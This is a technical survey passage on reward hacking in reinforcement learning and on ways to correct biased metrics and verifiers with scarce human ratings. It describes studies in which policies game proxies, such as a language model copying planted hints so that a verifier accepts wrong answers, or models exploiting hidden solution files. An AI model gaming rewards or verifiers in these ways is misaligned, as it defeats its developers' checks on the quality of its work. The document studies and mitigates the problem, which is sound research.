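Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is more specific about when harm occurs. The proxy must have a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses preferences to correct a faulty proxy, calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

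A made-up example shows how a metric can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Share of outputs | Metric score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 49.95% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good | 49.95% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Gamed | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Before training, the metric's correlation with quality is 0.98. If a developer then trains on the metric alone with β = 0.05, the formula for the exact optimum gives 45% gamed summaries. The average metric score rises from 0.55 to 0.83, while average quality falls from 0.55 to 0.43. At β = 0.1, with the same initial correlation, only 4% of summaries are gamed and average quality rises to 0.66.

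Human ratings could greatly reduce gaming. With *w* = 0.25, β = 0.05 and a human score that always equals true quality, less than 1% of summaries are gamed and average quality is 0.69. But 2,000 ratings of the reference model's summaries would include only about two gamed ones. If a reward model trained on those ratings mistakenly scored gamed summaries at 0.9, a third of the policy's summaries would be gamed at the same weight.

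Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the real improvement. Suppose optimisation raises the proxy by *g* standard deviations, measured on the reference policy's outputs. The true reward then rises, in its own standard deviations, by at least

(1/*r*)·(*g* − √((1 − *r*²)·χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved. For a language model answering a single prompt, it is the average ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability before, minus one, with the average taken over the trained policy's outputs. In the summary example, χ² is about 2 at β = 0.1, and the bound guarantees a real gain of at least 0.7 standard deviations. At β = 0.05, χ² is about 199 because gamed summaries have become hundreds of times as likely, and the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

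Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on three of Pan and colleagues' environments, and on a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. In the diabetes task they swapped the two rewards, so health was the true reward and cost was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and diabetes figures in thousands.

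| | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy + KL penalty | Proxy + χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

The KL penalty here compares the actions the two policies choose in each situation. In the simulators, the χ² penalty also compares the situations they reach, which matters when small changes add up over many steps. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can leave the patient in a very different condition. When a language model writes one answer to one prompt, this distinction disappears, and the two penalties gave similar results.

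So a metric can be useful even when it gets all of the weight, if the policy stays near the reference. But the table shows results for the penalty strength that worked best, and a developer would need some measure of true quality, such as human ratings, to find that strength.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

On tasks with checkable answers, developers often give all the weight to a verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a September analysis, study a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers it accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*), and it falls whenever

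*p*·(rate of change of *q*) > (1 − *q*)·(rate of change of *p*).

For example, if *p* rises from 60% to 70% while *q* rises from 50% to 60%, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 30% to 28%.

Moya and colleagues tested this with a language model of half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so the model could earn full reward by copying it. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected, and then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

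The formula for the exact optimum doesn't predict such a collapse, since equally rewarded answers should keep their relative odds. In a real network, though, an update that makes one answer more likely also affects others. Moya and colleagues show that accepted errors become more common if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour them even more. In this task, copying the hint was probably easier to learn than applying the rules.

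The outcome also depends on how many accepted answers are wrong at the start. In simpler simulations, reward and correctness rose together when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also prove that these errors can't be detected from the training record alone, because the prompts, answers and verdicts would be identical whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong. The proof assumes that whoever examines the record has no other information about correctness, so a person who reads the answers might still notice the mistakes.

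Checking some accepted answers fixed the problem in the digit task. The method makes answers that failed the check less likely, but leaves out the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. The final model answered correctly 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was checked, and 95.2% of the time when a quarter were. But the task had one planted flaw, and the checks were always right. Even a quarter is 250 times the rating rate in the summariser example.

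Verifiers may need closer supervision on hard tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text-based games, such as a hidden file with the solution, and tested existing models without training them. Across 12 models and four kinds of exploit, the average rate of exploitation was 17.2%. In a smaller test with five models, exploitation became more common as the puzzles got harder, for most models and games. Explicitly forbidding it reduced the rate, but not to zero. If a model already exploits flaws on hard tasks, training could reinforce that behaviour, although Roth and colleagues didn't test this.

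### Weak and strong scores for images

The damage from a heavily weighted score depends partly on how well that score predicts people's choices. Ba and colleagues measured this for four scores used to train image generators. CLIP, the text-matching score with the side effects described earlier, rated the image people preferred higher in 60.3% of pairs; guessing would give 50%. The figure was 72.9% for HPS, a model of human preferences, and 87.6% and 88.5% for ICT and HP, which Ba and colleagues call strong. An earlier paper with the same lead author introduced ICT and one of the two test datasets, so an independent test would be useful.

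The researchers then trained the same generator on different mixtures and counted how often a new image beat the original model's image on both strong scores.

| Training reward | Weight on the strong scores | Better on both strong scores |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0% | 23.8% |
| HPS only | 0% | 20.8% |
| Mixture 2:2:3:3 (ICT:HP:CLIP:HPS) | 40% | 26.2% |
| Mixture 1:1:1:1 | 50% | 26.6% |
| Mixture 2:3:2:3 | 50% | 28.3% |
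| Mixture 4:4:1:1 | 80% | 29.5% |
| HP only | 100% | 36.2% |

Mixtures that gave the strong scores more weight did slightly better. HPS seems to have had a lot of influence even with a tenth of the weight, since 79.9% of images from the 4:4:1:1 mixture scored higher on HPS than the original. This may be because HPS scores varied more or were easier to raise. Training on a strong score alone didn't always help, as ICT alone reached only 20.6%.

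These figures come from the scoring models themselves. Ba and colleagues also had ten people compare images from their own, more elaborate training method with those from some of the other models. People preferred the new method's images to the HP-only model's 61.3% of the time, to the 2:3:2:3 mixture's 79.6% of the time and to the untrained model's 76.3% of the time. The participants didn't compare these three models with each other, but the results suggest that people would prefer the HP-only model to the mixture, and that training on the mixture may not have improved the images at all.

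### When a simple automatic reward works

A carefully designed automatic reward can largely replace a reward model. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to imitate a strong reward model with features that a developer can understand. They started with length, giving one point per 100 words. For the first 1,000 to 1,500 training steps, the strong model's scores rose along with the length reward. They then fell steadily while the length reward kept rising.

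Kim and Seo then multiplied the length score by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct, so a 300-word answer in which half the sequences are repeats scores 1.5 instead of 3. This made the later decline smaller. Next they multiplied by a measure of how closely the answer's content matched the question. The strong model's scores then mostly rose along with the reward, though relevance on its own didn't work.

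The final version of the reward used all three features for open-ended questions. For questions with a constrained answer, such as how many films a series has, it ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. With this reward, the strong model's scores rose throughout training on both datasets. The resulting policies often improved more on chat benchmarks than policies trained with UltraRM-13B, one of the best open reward models at the time.

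No people judged these results. The strong reward model was trained on AI feedback, and GPT-4 judged the benchmarks. If both favour long, relevant answers, the hand-made reward may have reproduced that preference without making the answers more useful to people. Kim and Seo also added features one at a time, using the strong model's scores to see what was still missing, so the preference signal influenced the reward formula even though it had no weight in it.

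This suggests that when an automatic reward carries most of the weight, developers can use scarce ratings to find high-scoring outputs that people dislike among the policy's newest ones, then change the reward to penalise them. This is most likely to work if the reward covers most of what people want and a KL penalty or a short training run keeps the policy near outputs that people have already checked. A modest number of ratings can be enough if the gaming is common. When 5% of high-scoring outputs are bad, reading 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad output. When only 0.1% are bad, as in the summary example before training, it takes about 3,000 to get the same chance.

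## How can a few noisy ratings correct a biased metric?

Reading a policy's outputs can show a developer what is wrong with a metric, but someone still has to rewrite the metric by hand. Ratings can also correct it by calculation, most simply through a weighted average of the metric's scores and the ratings. To estimate a single number, such as the average quality of a policy's summaries, an exact formula gives the best weight.

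### The best weight for a single estimate

Suppose a metric always overstates the average quality by the same amount, *b*. The average of *n* independent ratings is right on average but has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of a single rating. If the ratings get weight *w*, the expected squared error of the blend is

(1 − *w*)²·*b*² + *w*²·σ²/*n*.

The first term comes from the metric's bias and the second from noise in the ratings. Setting the derivative to zero gives *w*·σ²/*n* = (1 − *w*)·*b*², and therefore

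**w\* = *b*²/(*b*² + σ²/*n*)**

With *b* = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the typical errors (the square roots of the expected squared errors) are:

| Ratings | Best weight on ratings | Error, metric alone | Error, ratings alone | Error, best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two sources should get equal weight when *n* = σ²/*b*², which is about six ratings here. Blending helps most around that point. With one rating, the metric should get most of the weight, and with 100 it should get very little. To calculate the weights, the developer has to know *b*, which can usually be estimated only from the ratings. With ten ratings, an estimate of a 0.2 bias would typically be off by about 0.16, so the calculated weights would be unreliable.

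### Why training breaks the formula

A bias that is the same for every output does no harm in training, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average score. Errors that differ between outputs are harmful. Training makes the outputs with the most inflated scores more common, so *b* grows.

In the earlier example with weak, good and gamed summaries, the metric overrated gamed summaries by 0.9 and scored the others correctly. Before training, 0.1% of the summaries were gamed, so the metric's average bias was 0.0009. After training on the metric alone with β = 0.05, 45% were gamed and the bias was 0.40. With ten ratings and σ = 0.5, the best weight on the ratings would rise from about 0.00003 before training to 0.87 after. A developer who fixed the weight based on the initial bias would have ignored the ratings almost completely.

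Smaller changes in the bias matter too. If the developer sets *w* = 0.62 for a bias of 0.2 and the bias then doubles to 0.4, the blend's typical error becomes 0.18, which is worse than using the ten ratings alone.

### Correcting instead of blending

A developer can instead use the ratings to measure the metric's error and subtract it. Suppose the metric averages 0.70 on 10,000 unrated summaries. On 200 others, chosen at random, it averages 0.68 while people's ratings average 0.58. The metric is therefore about 0.10 too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. An equal blend of 0.70 and 0.58 gives 0.64, which still contains much of the metric's bias.

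The corrected estimate is slightly above the raters' own average of 0.58 because the 200 rated summaries seem to have been a little worse than usual, with a metric score of 0.68 instead of 0.70. The metric is useful here only for comparing the two samples, so its overall bias cancels out. In general,

estimate = average rating + λ·(average metric score on unrated outputs − average metric score on rated outputs).

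The tuning factor λ sets how much weight the estimate gives the metric's comparison. With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the ratings, and with λ = 1 it equals the 0.60 above. If the rated outputs are a random sample, the bracketed term is zero on average, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate, and Chaganty and colleagues applied the idea to language systems in 2018. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, develops it into a general method with confidence intervals. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the factor that minimises the variance for *n* rated and *N* unrated outputs:

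λ\* = Cov(rating, metric) / ((1 + *n*/*N*)·Var(metric)).

When *N* is much larger than *n*, λ\* is the average rise in ratings for each extra point on the metric. If ratings rise by only half a point, λ\* is about 0.5 and the estimate in the example is 0.59. The two scores don't need a common scale, because λ converts one into the other. Even a metric that tends to fall when quality rises can help if λ is negative. In practice, developers estimate λ from the same few ratings, which introduces a small bias that shrinks quickly as ratings accumulate.

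### How many ratings this saves

With plenty of unrated outputs, using the metric reduces the number of ratings needed by a fraction about equal to the square of the correlation between individual ratings and the metric. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of the ratings, but 0.3 saves only 9%.

Noise in the ratings lowers their correlation with the metric, even if the metric is good. Chaganty and colleagues separate the effect of this noise from the quality of the metric. Let ρ be the metric's correlation with the average judgement of many raters, and let γ be the variance between raters of the same output divided by the variance in real quality between outputs. The share of ratings saved by using the metric is then ρ²/(1 + γ). For their ratings of overall summary quality, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric could have saved only half of the ratings.

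With crowdworkers' ratings and metrics such as ROUGE, they saved 7–13%. They estimate that the same metrics would have saved roughly 30–40% with noise-free ratings. One way they reduced noise was to have workers edit a summary until it was good, then measure how much the workers had changed. This lowered γ to 0.36 but more than doubled the price per summary, to about $0.40. They prove that no unbiased method can do better in the worst case with the same metric and ratings, so larger savings require a better metric, less noisy ratings or some tolerance for bias.

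Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested a method of correcting a metric with a few human ratings on six datasets of machine translations. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 translations with ratings and 800 with the ratings hidden, then estimated the difference in quality between two systems. When they relied on GEMBA alone, a metric that uses a language model as judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from ratings alone. In their simulations, however, the standard significance test could give too many false positives when there were few ratings, so they offer a permutation test as a safer alternative.

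### Carrying the correction into training

A corrected average can't be used to train a policy, because the correction has to differ between outputs. Several methods from 2026 make corrections that vary by output by adjusting the training loss or its gradient.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt DPO to a large set of pairs labelled by a language model and a small set labelled by people. The language model also labels the small set, and the corrected loss is

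L = L_AI(large set) − [L_AI(small set) − L_human(small set)].

A pair in the small set contributes to the bracket only if the two labels differ, so the human labels matter most where the automatic judge is wrong. In their bound on the policy's shortfall, if people and the judge disagree on a tenth of pairs, the part that depends on human labels is the same as it would be with ten times as many labels and no judge.

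In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a small model to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the preference labels to imitate a poor automatic judge, then restored the correct label on 20% of the pairs. After ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, the model wrote more positive reviews than the starting model 83.9% of the time. This rose to 93.3% with the corrected loss and 96.1% with all labels correct. GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels, and another model scored the reviews. The corrected loss also beat ordinary DPO on summaries, where people had supplied the original labels.

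However, random flips are easy to correct. If people always prefer one review to another, a judge with 40% of its labels flipped still picks that review 60% of the time, so the flips weaken the preference without reversing it. A judge biased towards long answers would reverse many preferences in favour of the longer answer, which is closer to the problem developers face. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators, using several kinds of synthetic judge, and reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels alone.

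Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, published in September, argue that removing all the bias can be a mistake when ratings are very scarce. A full correction carries noise that more automatic labels can't reduce, because it comes from the small human-labelled set. They therefore apply only a share *a* of the correction. If B is the size of the bias in the gradient and S is the variance in the human-labelled gradients that the automatic ones can't predict, the best share is approximately

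*a*\* = B²/(B² + S/*n*).

This is the same formula as for w\*, but the weight now applies to the correction. In the 10,000-summary example, suppose the metric's true bias is 0.10 and S is 0.25. With 200 ratings, the developer should subtract 89% of the measured error. With ten ratings, the developer should subtract only 29%, because the measurement is mostly noise.

Frankel and colleagues re-estimate the share during training, which also helps if the bias grows. For GRPO, they score some groups of answers with both a trusted source and the automatic one, and normalise each source separately before mixing. They report better results than earlier correction methods when training reward models and when using DPO and GRPO, on language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their largest DPO test used UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from GPT-4, so it doesn't show how well the method handles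 human raters.

A developer can also choose which outputs people rate. *RLTHF* (2025) combines labels from a language model with human labels on a targeted 6–7% of pairs, then uses the resulting reward model to relabel the whole dataset. On two standard datasets of human preferences, policies trained this way won more comparisons than policies trained on all the human labels, and clearly more than policies trained with the same number of randomly placed human labels. One explanation it offers is that full human datasets contain noisy and biased labels. But targeted labels aren't a random sample. If people check only the pairs that look suspicious, the metric's error on those pairs overstates its error elsewhere, so a developer can't use them directly in the correction formula.

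### Repairing the reward function

The correction can also become part of the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill describe Preference-Based Reward Repair, which adds a learned correction *g* to the proxy:

repaired reward = proxy + *g*.

A neural network computes *g* for every step the policy takes, and the corrections add up over a whole run. The correction starts at zero, and each round of repair then works as follows:

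1. Train a policy on the repaired reward as it stands.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a reference policy, which can be mediocre.
3. Ask which run is better in pairs that contain one of each.
4. Refit *g* to all the preferences so far.

If the policy is gaming the proxy, its runs score highly on the proxy but lose to the reference policy's runs in human comparisons. Comparing two of the gaming policy's own runs would be less informative, because both might be bad in the same way.

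The preferences alone don't determine *g*. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to a run where a car blocks a motorway ramp and 6 to a run where it merges normally, and people prefer the merge. Adding 5 points to the merge would reverse the ranking, but so would taking 5 points from the blocked ramp. The loss therefore has three terms:

L = L_pref + λ₁·mean[*g*(run 1)² + *g*(run 2)²] + λ₂·mean[*g*(preferred run)²].

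L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss for the repaired reward. The λ₁ term discourages any correction to pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The λ₂ term applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. Its penalty is 25λ₂ for raising the merge's reward by 5 points and zero for lowering the blocked ramp's, so the correction mostly takes reward away from bad behaviour. This suits proxies that give too much reward, which is the usual cause of gaming. The λ₁ and λ₂ terms fade over the rounds so that the preferences can eventually override this assumption.

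Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was treatment cost and the true goal was health. The fourth environment was a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. Standing at a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, which satisfies the proxy but not the true reward. The reference policies imitated real governments' measures in the pandemic task and a few demonstrations in the traffic and diabetes tasks. On the grid, the reference policy had learned to water only some of the tomatoes.

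The comparison methods included:

- training on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, using the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties;
- learning a reward from preferences alone, with and without such a penalty;
- learning an additive correction with the ordinary preference loss.

After two rounds of repair, the new method did much better than all of these in every environment except traffic, where it matched learning from preferences alone. By the end it had equalled or beaten them in all four environments, and its policies outperformed the reference policies in each. Its results were also steadier in most environments. Some of the other methods got worse as more preferences arrived, and a developer without access to the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

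Both the two extra loss terms and the reference comparisons seem to matter. Removing the extra terms made training less stable and lowered the true reward. Without them, the correction gave too much reward to the reference policy's mediocre actions, because those actions had won comparisons against something worse. Without the reference comparisons, the three-term loss needed more preferences, except in traffic.

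The experiments used only simulated preferences. A program computed each run's true reward and drew a label from the Bradley-Terry model, so the labels were noisy but had no systematic bias. Real people would also find the comparisons hard, since one diabetes run lasts 5,760 steps. The main results average only three training runs per method. In the diabetes task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes noise-free preferences of a different kind from those in the experiments.

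### Residual rewards and corrective actions

Robotics researchers have tried a similar correction on tasks where the proxy is incomplete but roughly aligned with the goal. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) starts from a prior reward, such as the distance between a robot's hand and an object, and trains a network on preferences to learn a correction that is added to it. The network also receives the prior reward as an input, so it can learn, for example, to discount very high values.

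In one test with a simulated button-pressing robot, the researchers took a reward model learned from demonstrations and trained it further on preferences, but success stalled at 20%. When they left that model unchanged and added a separate correction, success reached 100%. Across eight simulated tasks, adding corrections to hand-written rewards, rewards written by GPT-5 and rewards learned from demonstrations generally beat learning from preferences alone. A script with access to the true reward supplied the preferences in these tests. When the researchers ran policies trained in simulation on a real robot arm, the policies also reached high success rates in fewer steps than the baseline.

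Cao and colleagues' method indirectly sets a weight between the prior reward and the preferences, although they present it as a way to avoid tuning one. They rescale the prior reward to a standard deviation of 1 and limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step, so the correction can change the gap between two actions by at most 2 standard deviations. If the prior reward overrates a gamed action by more than that, the correction cannot fully correct the error, however many preferences are collected.

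In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' environments, this kind of residual correction was one of the weaker methods, even with many preferences. Their results probably differ because their proxies led the policy to bad behaviour, and the residual method had no reference policy to guide it towards better behaviour.

Preferences show that one run is better than another but not what the policy should have done. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, let a person look at a short stretch of behaviour, pick a moment and name a better action. The policy chooses actions by their estimated long-term value, Q. For a situation *s* where the person suggested action *a*ᴸ, training reduces the margin loss

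max over *a* of [Q(*s*, *a*) + *l*(*a*ᴸ, *a*)] − Q(*s*, *a*ᴸ),

where *l* is zero for the suggested action and a fixed positive margin for every other. The loss reaches zero only when the suggested action beats every alternative by the full margin.

The method first trains on these suggestions alone, then on the proxy reward and the suggestions together, so that the effect of a suggestion spreads to the situations that lead up to it. To save human effort, a slightly older copy of the policy supplies an action where nobody suggested one. In Atari games and simulated motorway driving, with both simulated and real labellers, the combination aligned better with people's preferences than the comparison methods and needed less data. Jiang, Feng and colleagues attribute this to the two signals usually being wrong in different situations, so each can correct the other. If the labeller and the proxy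 made the same mistakes, combining them would help much less.

### Treating the metric as evidence

The methods so far take a metric's score at face value until ratings contradict it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a more cautious reading in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the reward function that a developer wrote as evidence about what the developer wanted. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the central assumption: a developer is likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the *training* environment. By Bayes' rule,

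P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward)·P(true reward).

Suppose a developer picks an overlap metric after looking only at readable summaries. The true goal could be overlap alone, or overlap and readability together. Either goal would have led to the same choice, so if both were equally plausible before, they still are. Now suppose the policy can write either an unreadable summary, worth 1.0 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second, or a readable one, worth 0.8 under both. The unreadable summary scores higher on the metric, but its expected value is only 0.55, so a policy that accounts for the uncertainty writes the readable one. A single human rating of an unreadable summary would give the developer strong evidence about which goal is right, while another rating of a readable one would give almost none.

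The method therefore identifies where the metric's score is uncertain, and a policy can avoid those areas until someone has rated outputs there. But it relies on the proxy having worked well in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold in their environments, where the proxy leads to bad behaviour from the start. Developers also need a set of possible goals that includes the real one, and that set is much harder to put together for open-ended text than for this two-goal example.

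Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study how to combine conflicting sources of evidence. If the model of how each source produces its evidence is right, the standard method is to multiply their likelihoods. Suppose a summary's quality is 0.9 according to the metric and 0.3 according to the ratings, each with a standard error of 0.1. If both likelihoods are bell curves, multiplying them gives an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.07. This standard error is smaller than that of either source, even though both sources make a value of 0.6 very unlikely.

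A gap this large suggests that at least one of the models is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the system should then fall back on a broader range of possible rewards. Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, is designed to be cautious while keeping what the sources agree on. They tested it only in a toy environment, and every method they compared had to give up some information to become more cautious. For a developer with a metric and a few ratings, a large disagreement on some type of output is a reason to collect more ratings of that type before choosing a weight.

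### Coverage and shared bias

Ratings can correct a metric only on the kinds of output that raters have seen. In the gamed-summary example, 200 ratings collected before training would probably cover no gamed summaries, so the corrected metric would be as easy to game as the original.

Xia and colleagues adjust for mismatches between the old and new data by weighting each human-labelled output by how much more often it occurs in the new data than in the old. But a gamed summary would need a weight of about 450, so the correction could depend entirely on one person's rating. If the old data contain no gamed summaries, reweighting can't correct for them. Their theory rules out both cases by assuming the weights stay within fixed limits. Capping large weights reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. It is usually safer to keep rating the policy's newest outputs, as reward repair does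 in every round.

The methods also treat the average rating as the truth. If raters share a bias of 0.1 and σ is 0.5, that bias exceeds the typical noise in the average once there are more than 25 ratings. Correction can then make a good metric worse by adding the raters' preference for flattery, or their mistakes if the policy has learned to mislead them.

Disagreement between raters doesn't reveal errors they all share. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that lowers the reward where several value estimates or annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid environments. The annotators were synthetic, and the method assumes that large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty. If raters all fell for the same false claim, they would agree with one another, and the method would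 discount the reward less. To find such an error, a developer needs a different source of judgement, such as experts with enough time to check the claim.

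## Is a weighted sum the right way to combine the two signals?

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one signal offset a loss on the other, and *w* only sets how large that gain must be. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that this is wrong for requirements such as safety, legality and privacy, because a gain in user satisfaction shouldn't make up for violating them.

The problem can be worse with reward models, because their scores have no upper limit. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare two responses with a reference response. People would prefer the first to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They would prefer the second 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The Bradley-Terry scores, measured from the reference, are 2.2 + 2.2 for the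 first response and −0.2 + 4.6 for the second. Both add up to 4.4, so a sum with equal weights rates the responses as equally good, although the second is slightly worse than the reference on helpfulness.

One alternative is to judge each answer by its lower score. In the earlier three-answer example, no weighted sum selected the useful answer once it scored 0.6 on both signals. This rule does select it, because the lower score is 0.2 for the answer that games the metric and 0.3 for the one that flatters. Tchebycheff scalarisation, one of the methods that *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists, generalises the idea by minimising the largest weighted shortfall from a target. However, raising the higher score does not increase the reward, so if the human score is the lower one, the policy learns only from the noisier signal.

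### Letting a verifier decide first

A gate gives one signal strict priority. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe a method of this kind from Meta, called HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). A verifier sorts the answers to a prompt into accepted and rejected, and a reward model ranks the answers within each class. If *u* is an answer's position between the lowest reward-model score in its class (0) and the highest (1), its reward is

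- −δ + 2δ*u* if the verifier rejects it, and
- 1 − δ + 2δ*u* if the verifier accepts it.

With δ = 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as δ is below 0.5, no reward-model score can give a rejected answer a higher reward than an accepted one. The reward model also provides a training signal when every answer passes or every answer fails. HERO gives more weight to prompts where the reward model's scores vary widely.

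Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems with easily checked answers and compared HERO with a plain weighted sum at three weights. They tested the models on four sets of easily checked problems and on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. GPT-4o marked the models' answers on HardVerify-Math against reference solutions.

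| Reward | Easily checked tasks | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Sum, verifier weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The reward model was trained on labels of whether answers were correct, so the experiment tests how the two signals are combined but provides little evidence about human ratings. The best plain sum beat the verifier alone by only 0.4 points on each test. On HardVerify-Math, HERO beat that sum by nearly 12 points, or about 30 problems.

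HERO probably does well because verifiers reject many correct answers. On responses to the HardVerify-Math problems, one checker accepted no wrong answers but missed 32% of the correct ones, and another missed 61%. The reward model, with a low threshold, recognised 92% of the correct answers but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones. It is therefore unreliable by itself, but it can still identify correct answers that the verifier rejected. When Tao and colleagues used it to grade only the rejected answers, the trained model scored 61.4 and 68.4, achieving most of the improvement.

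The comparison doesn't prove that a weighted sum can't work. If the reward model's scores run from 0 to 1 and have a weight of 0.1, with the other 0.9 on the verifier, rejected answers get between 0 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1. HERO's arrangement is almost the same, yet a sum with these weights did much worse in the experiment, so something else must explain the difference. The reward model's raw scores rose above 40 in some runs, and if they weren't rescaled before being added, the reward model had far more influence than a weight of 0.1 suggests. HERO also stretches the scores to fill the whole range within each class, and it gives some prompts extra weight, which helped too. Without that extra weight, it scored 60.8 and 69.4. Chance may also have contributed, since the sum that gave the verifier 90% of the weight did worse on the easily checked tasks than either signal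 alone.

Tao and colleagues also trained on the reward model alone. On hard-to-check problems, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to over 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero at step 150. On easily checked problems, accuracy reached about 80% and stayed there. The collapse shows how badly a policy can game a reward model, but not that a blend would have collapsed in the same way. The settings for the 4-billion-parameter model also had no KL penalty, which may have made the collapse more likely.

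Gating depends on the verifier's accuracy. An answer that the verifier wrongly accepts outranks every honest answer that it rejects, however much people dislike the accepted answer. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems that the verifier handled badly, HERO scored 59.0 on HardVerify-Math, about the same as the reward model alone (59.2). The narrow range also protects less than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every answer in a group fails, this scales the reward model's small differences up to full size, whatever the value of δ.

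Developers can also use a gate to limit human approval. Han and colleagues suggest this for Meta's hearts, which would count only when helpfulness is high. An overlap metric is harder to use as a gate because it has no natural pass mark. With a cutoff of 0.5, a summary scoring 0.49 loses to every summary scoring 0.51, although the metric isn't accurate enough to justify that.

### Setting targets instead of weights

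Developers can also decide how high each score should go and let training find the weights. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call the value at which a reward stops tracking quality its proxy point. Their best method looks for the policy closest to the reference model whose average score on each reward *k* equals its proxy point θ*ₖ*. It does this by maximising

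−KL + Σ μ*ₖ*·(average *rₖ* − θ*ₖ*)

and adjusting each weight μ*ₖ* during training. If the target for a metric is 0.21 and the policy averages 0.19, the metric's weight rises. If the policy averages 0.23, the weight falls and can become negative, so that the policy loses reward for raising the metric further.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was METEOR, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference and also counts synonyms. The other measured whether the line and the reference had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. "Quality" was the average of several other automatic measures, so the experiment used no human ratings.

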